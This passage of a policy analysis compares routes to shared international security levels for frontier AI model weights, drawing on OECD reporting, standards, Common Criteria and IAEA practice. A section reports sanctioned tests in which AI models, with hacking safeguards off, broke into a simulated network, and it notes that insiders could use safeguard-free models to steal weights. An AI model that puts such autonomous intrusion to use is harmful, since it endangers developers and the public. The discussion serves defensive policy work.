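The EU's minimum may still influence how developers protect weights elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code could indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. This is more plausible for weights than for most products. A carmaker can fit different brakes in different countries, but a developer that sells one model in Paris and San Francisco has a single set of weights to protect. The Code's register must include every copy in every location, and a signatory that leaves one poorly guarded in Virginia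 has not met its Security Goal in Europe.

That mechanism doesn't cover companies that haven't signed. Even if Chinese developers joined one day, the same security level might not protect them as well, because guards and locks are of little use against a domestic agency that can order the company to let it in. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state that steals in secret, and RAND warns that companies have a much harder task where intelligence services use state power against targets in their own country.

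## How could shared wording become a shared set of levels?

Shared wording could plausibly become shared levels in four ways: a new question on the OECD's reporting form, a revised Hiroshima Code, an international technical standard, or an agreement between governments to accept each other's audits. Neither the G7, the OECD nor the international network of AI safety institutes seems to have proposed a common scale for weight security. The closest step in 2025 and 2026 was the OECD's new questionnaire, which makes companies' answers easier to compare but has no question about how strong their defences are.

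| Route | Who would decide | How it would produce levels | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD questionnaire | The OECD and G7 governments | Companies state which attackers they can stop | Nobody checks the answers |
| Hiroshima Code | G7 governments | Action 6 names the attackers | All the governments have to agree, and each can still apply the text differently |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies | Each level gets its own measures and tests | Drafting takes years |
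| Mutual recognition | Governments that trust each other's auditors | A level confirmed in one country counts in the others | Trust runs out at the higher levels |

### A question on the OECD's form

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces most of the free text about security with tick-boxes. Physical access to servers now has its own box. Others cover storing weights in access-controlled environments, screening staff before hiring them and escalating insider risks.

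The boxes still don't separate weak security from strong. BadgeCo, the invented company where 120 engineers can read the weights, could tick four of the five listed protections for valuable assets, because it limits access by role, logs it, stores the weights on controlled servers and has its staff sign confidentiality agreements. VaultCo, with its guards and two-person approvals, might tick the same four. A company can also skip the boxes and describe its approach in general terms under "other".

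Levels would fit naturally in Question 1A of the form. It covers the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable, with the Seoul Commitments as an example, and invites companies to explain how their precautions increase with a model's capabilities. The OECD could add: "Which of these could your defences stop from copying your most dangerous unpublished model: a lone professional hacker, a ten-person criminal group, an engineer with access to the weights, or a state? Who tested this, and when?"

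The OECD's reporting form is probably the quickest route to shared levels. The G7 committed to a monitoring mechanism in March 2024, and the OECD launched the first form 11 months later and the second 15 months after that. According to an OECD meeting summary, ministers in the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD supports, have also said that the form's scope could be improved.

However, a company could give the most flattering answer. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check whether an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for inaccurate answers, but only if someone discovers them. The question about who did the testing would help. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues,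 2026) similarly recommends that companies disclose which parts of their reports outsiders have audited, who those outsiders were and what they found.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that some companies may also resist easier comparison because it would expose their gaps, and describe an earlier study in which participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. The form's broad audience is another problem. The 50-plus organisations that have pledged to use the new version include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP (OECD, 2026). A question about state attackers would make no sense for the school, so the OECD would have to limit it to developers of the most capable models. This shouldn't be difficult, because the form already distinguishes developers from organisations that only use AI.

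### Revising the Hiroshima Code

The G7 could use its promised review of the Code to add two sentences to Action 6. The first would have each organisation state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, and the second would set minimum defences for models above a certain level of danger.

The argument for this route is that G7 wording gets reused, as Action 6 was in the EU and Japan. Better wording would probably be reused too, and 57 countries now belong to a group of governments that support the Hiroshima process.

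Since 2023, however, progress has been on the questionnaire, which the OECD still organises around the Code's original 11 actions. Governments would have to agree on a revision to the Code, and they now disagree about how much to ask of AI companies. The EU's own code specifies an attacker that companies should defend against, while the Trump administration prefers companies to police themselves. Even if governments agreed on a minimum, each could decide whether to make it binding.

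### An international technical standard

A standard could go into far more detail than the Code or the questionnaire by listing the measures and tests for each level. A law, an insurer or a customer could then require a particular level by citing the standard. Action 10 of the Code already encourages companies to help develop international standards and use them, including for cybersecurity policies.

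Drafters could start from RAND's levels, the draft SL5 standard, ETSI's baseline for AI systems and the security appendix to the EU's code. They could also use the minimum standards due under the White House Accord in January 2027, if those cover weights. They would still have to settle the questions that divided RAND's experts, such as how many people may have direct access at level 3.

The main problem is that international standards commonly take around three years to write, because national bodies have to reach broad agreement. Companies that might have to meet the standard also send experts to help draft it. These experts know more about guarding weights than almost anyone else, but they have an interest in a level 3 that looks like what their companies already do.

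### What the Common Criteria show about trust

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The maker states what its product should protect and against which threats. A laboratory approved by a national authority tests those claims, and the authority issues a certificate. Under a separate agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries accept certain certificates from one another without repeating the tests.

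Certificates can carry one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, or EALs. These grade how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more secure product. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, describes EAL1 as "functionally tested" and EAL2 as "structurally tested". At higher levels, evaluators study the design and source code more closely and look for weaknesses that a more capable attacker might use.

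The version of the arrangement ratified in September 2014 generally limits recognition to EAL2, down from EAL4, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. The arrangement also covers certificates based on shared requirements that members have written for particular kinds of product.

The cut-off makes sense because so much depends on the evaluator's skill. Two competent laboratories should get the same result when they test whether a firewall's functions work as described, but they may well disagree about whether an expert could get through it. A government that accepts a foreign certificate has to rely on a judgement it did not make, and it may prefer to do its own evaluations of the products that protect its secrets.

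Smaller groups of countries have achieved more. Some European countries recognise each other's certificates at higher levels, and BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* describes a continuous exchange of information between them. The European Union later based a certification scheme in EU law on this agreement. France and Germany also accept each other's certificates from tests of a fixed length. In the *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, published by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, the two sides plan to build trust in each other's technical judgement and discuss their differences openly.

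Fixed-length tests would suit weight security. If five testers spend 20 days on the dummy-file test described earlier, officials in Paris and Tokyo can understand what happened, even if they disagree about which security level the result shows. Mutual recognition would also reduce a security risk, because a company that sells its model in ten countries would not have to let ten teams of auditors examine its defences.

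The comparison with AI companies fails in two ways. First, evaluators can test a fixed version of a firewall, but weight security depends on a whole organisation, including its staff, buildings and suppliers. VaultCo could pass an audit on Monday and give 50 more people access on Tuesday. Second, countries broadly accept each other's certificates where the testing is least demanding, but the most capable models need protection against criminal groups, rogue engineers and perhaps states. A worldwide agreement modelled on the Common Criteria might therefore stop just below the levels that frontier developers need.

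### What nuclear guidance shows about levels

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, has taken a different approach. The IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities*, in its 2021 edition, uses five example levels, with level 1 the strictest. (RAND numbers its levels the other way, so "level 1" could cause some alarming misunderstandings between the two fields.)

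An operator lists every function its facility must perform, such as cooling the fuel or controlling who enters, and works out what would happen if an attacker compromised each one. It assigns stricter levels to functions whose compromise would have worse consequences. Each level has fixed requirements, such as limits on communication with less protected systems, but the operator can choose the equipment that meets them. Setting the requirements, carrying them out and checking the result should each be done by a separate team.

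A government can separately describe the adversaries that facilities should be ready for, in a "design basis threat". Operators should review their risk assessments if the government decides that those adversaries have become more capable, after an incident or the discovery of a serious vulnerability, and at regular intervals.

The IAEA treats trustworthiness checks as part of nuclear security and warns that attackers can deceive guards, engineers or contractors into helping them. Its separate guide to insider threats covers background checks, escorts for visitors, dividing sensitive tasks between people and requiring two people to be present. The AI pledges address all of this with phrases such as "insider threat safeguards".

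The IAEA's nuclear security guidance is not binding, but the agency's director general writes that the vast majority of member states have adopted it for use in national regulations. The head of the agency is bound to speak well of its work, but the drafting process does give governments some reason to use the guidance. Their experts help write each text, and every member state then has 120 days to comment on the draft. The members include the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, so countries that spy on each other can evidently still agree on security guidance.

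The IAEA's approach would also help decide which models need which level, which RAND's scale leaves open. Governments could assign levels by the consequences of theft, so that a model that can help design a biological weapon gets a stricter level than one that writes marketing copy. They could then state separately which attackers each level has to stop.

Nuclear power is a much easier case, though. Governments license nuclear plants, know where all of them are and usually have a specialist regulator that can demand an operator's records. Most have no equivalent for AI developers. Engineers also understand what happens when a reactor loses its cooling, whereas a model's danger is estimated from tests that its developer often runs and interprets. Finally, a country that guards its reactors badly puts its own people at risk first. The victims of a stolen model could be anywhere, so its home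 government has less reason to insist on expensive protection.

### Objections to common levels

Companies worry about giving information to attackers. Participants in the OECD's 2024 pilot raised concerns about the confidentiality of sensitive answers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. Publishing the requirements for a level seems fairly safe. The IAEA publishes its levels, while operators can classify their site security plans. Publishing each company's level is riskier, because a thief who learned that one developer was at SL2 and the others were at SL4 would know which one to target. It is probably better for governments to see the exact level and for the public to see only whether a company meets the minimum for its models. Companies then couldn't report a level above the minimum in their public OECD answers,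 which is a real drawback of using the questionnaire.

Governments are unlikely to share their best defensive knowledge with rivals. They may know about an attack because they use it themselves, and an intelligence agency that hopes to steal foreign weights does not want them well protected. This matters less at SL1 to SL3, where most of the measures are familiar commercial practice. At SL5 it nearly rules out a shared level, because RAND thinks companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. The most likely outcome is that many countries share levels up to about SL3, allies work together on SL4, and each government keeps its best methods for SL5 to itself. That would be useful, but Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that can do all the work of improving AI, so a worldwide scale that ends at SL3 would not cover the models whose theft would matter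 most.

Strict levels also favour large firms. Guards, isolated rooms and background checks cost about as much for a company with 50 employees as for one with 500, and large companies already have security departments. Tying levels to a model's capabilities would help, since most small developers would then stay at the lowest levels. A small developer with a dangerous model could rent space in a data centre that has already passed an audit at the right level, and the OECD's form has boxes for companies that delegate security to a provider. However, renting shifts the advantage to the big cloud companies, and the small developer still has to guard against its own insiders. Governments could reduce the burden by paying for the first audit.

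The hardest objection is that a scale for preventing theft can cover a model only until its developer publishes the weights. The EU's code has the same limit. If strict levels are expensive, a company could avoid the cost by publishing its model. Governments would need a separate rule about which models are too dangerous to publish.

Published models also affect everyone else's security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency partly attributes the falling cost of attacks to "cheap, capable open models". It adds that the attackers are using old weaknesses, so ordinary good practice still helps. But a developer that publishes no models may still have to defend its weights against attackers using models that others have published.

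### A break-in for $168

RAND's attacker classes include a budget for each operation, and a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggests that those budgets will not stay accurate for long. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network the institute had built. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in.

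OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra, released about two and a half months earlier, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt.

Several conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, similar to the access an attacker with an existing foothold would have. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, though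 this also left fewer ways in. But the models had no passwords or internet access, and the institute considers the result a minimum estimate of what they can do.

Results were more mixed in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39 percent, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Some systems can evidently still keep these models out.

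RAND's weakest class of attacker is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. At the median price, that would pay for five attempts on Zero Energy, which would take a little over three days if run one after another. The $10,000 allowed for the next class would pay for 59. An amateur can't simply buy this ability, since OpenAI released the model with safeguards and vets people who want fewer restrictions. The institute also didn't place Zero Energy on RAND's scale or put any model weights inside it. The test therefore shows that a small budget no longer implies a small amount of skilled work, but not that an amateur can defeat SL2 or SL3.

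The result is more worrying for insider security than for outside attacks. An attacker who starts with a foothold inside the network is in roughly the same position as an employee who has no access to the weights. Such an employee once needed rare skills to reach them. In 2025, Anthropic justified leaving sophisticated insiders out of its ASL-3 standard partly on the grounds that so few employees could steal the weights. With a version of a model like Astra that has no safeguards, an employee without those skills, such as a salesperson, might be able to try. Staff at an AI company may also find it easier than outsiders to get hold of such a version. A thief who can remove a stolen model's safeguards could then use it to help steal weights from other developers.

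An attacker with $10,000 can now do far more hacking than before, but bribing a guard or hiding a recorder in a conference room costs about as much as it did. A single budget for each class of attacker therefore no longer works well. A shared scale should describe network attacks, insiders and physical intrusion separately at each level. The institute's next version of Zero Energy will make part of this distinction by testing attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that begin with a foothold inside it.

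A scale could also replace the budget for network attacks with a reference attacker that anyone can reproduce. For example, a company might pass a level if GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards off and an ordinary employee's login, fails to copy a dummy weight file in 100 attempts. At Zero Energy's median price, this would cost about $17,000. Every six months, the safety institutes could replace the model with the strongest one available, and companies would have to retake the test. A pass would be weak evidence of security against a better model or a more skilful human using the same one, so the certificate should name the model and have an expiry date.

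The slower routes would struggle to keep up with new models. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it. A standard that took three years to write and specified today's attacker would be out of date before anyone could adopt it. Its drafters would do better to fix the parts that change slowly, such as which dangers call for which level, and define the reference attacker in a separate list that the institutes can revise without reopening the standard. Somebody would also have to pay the institutes to maintain that list and give them early access to new models, which most governments have not yet agreed to do.
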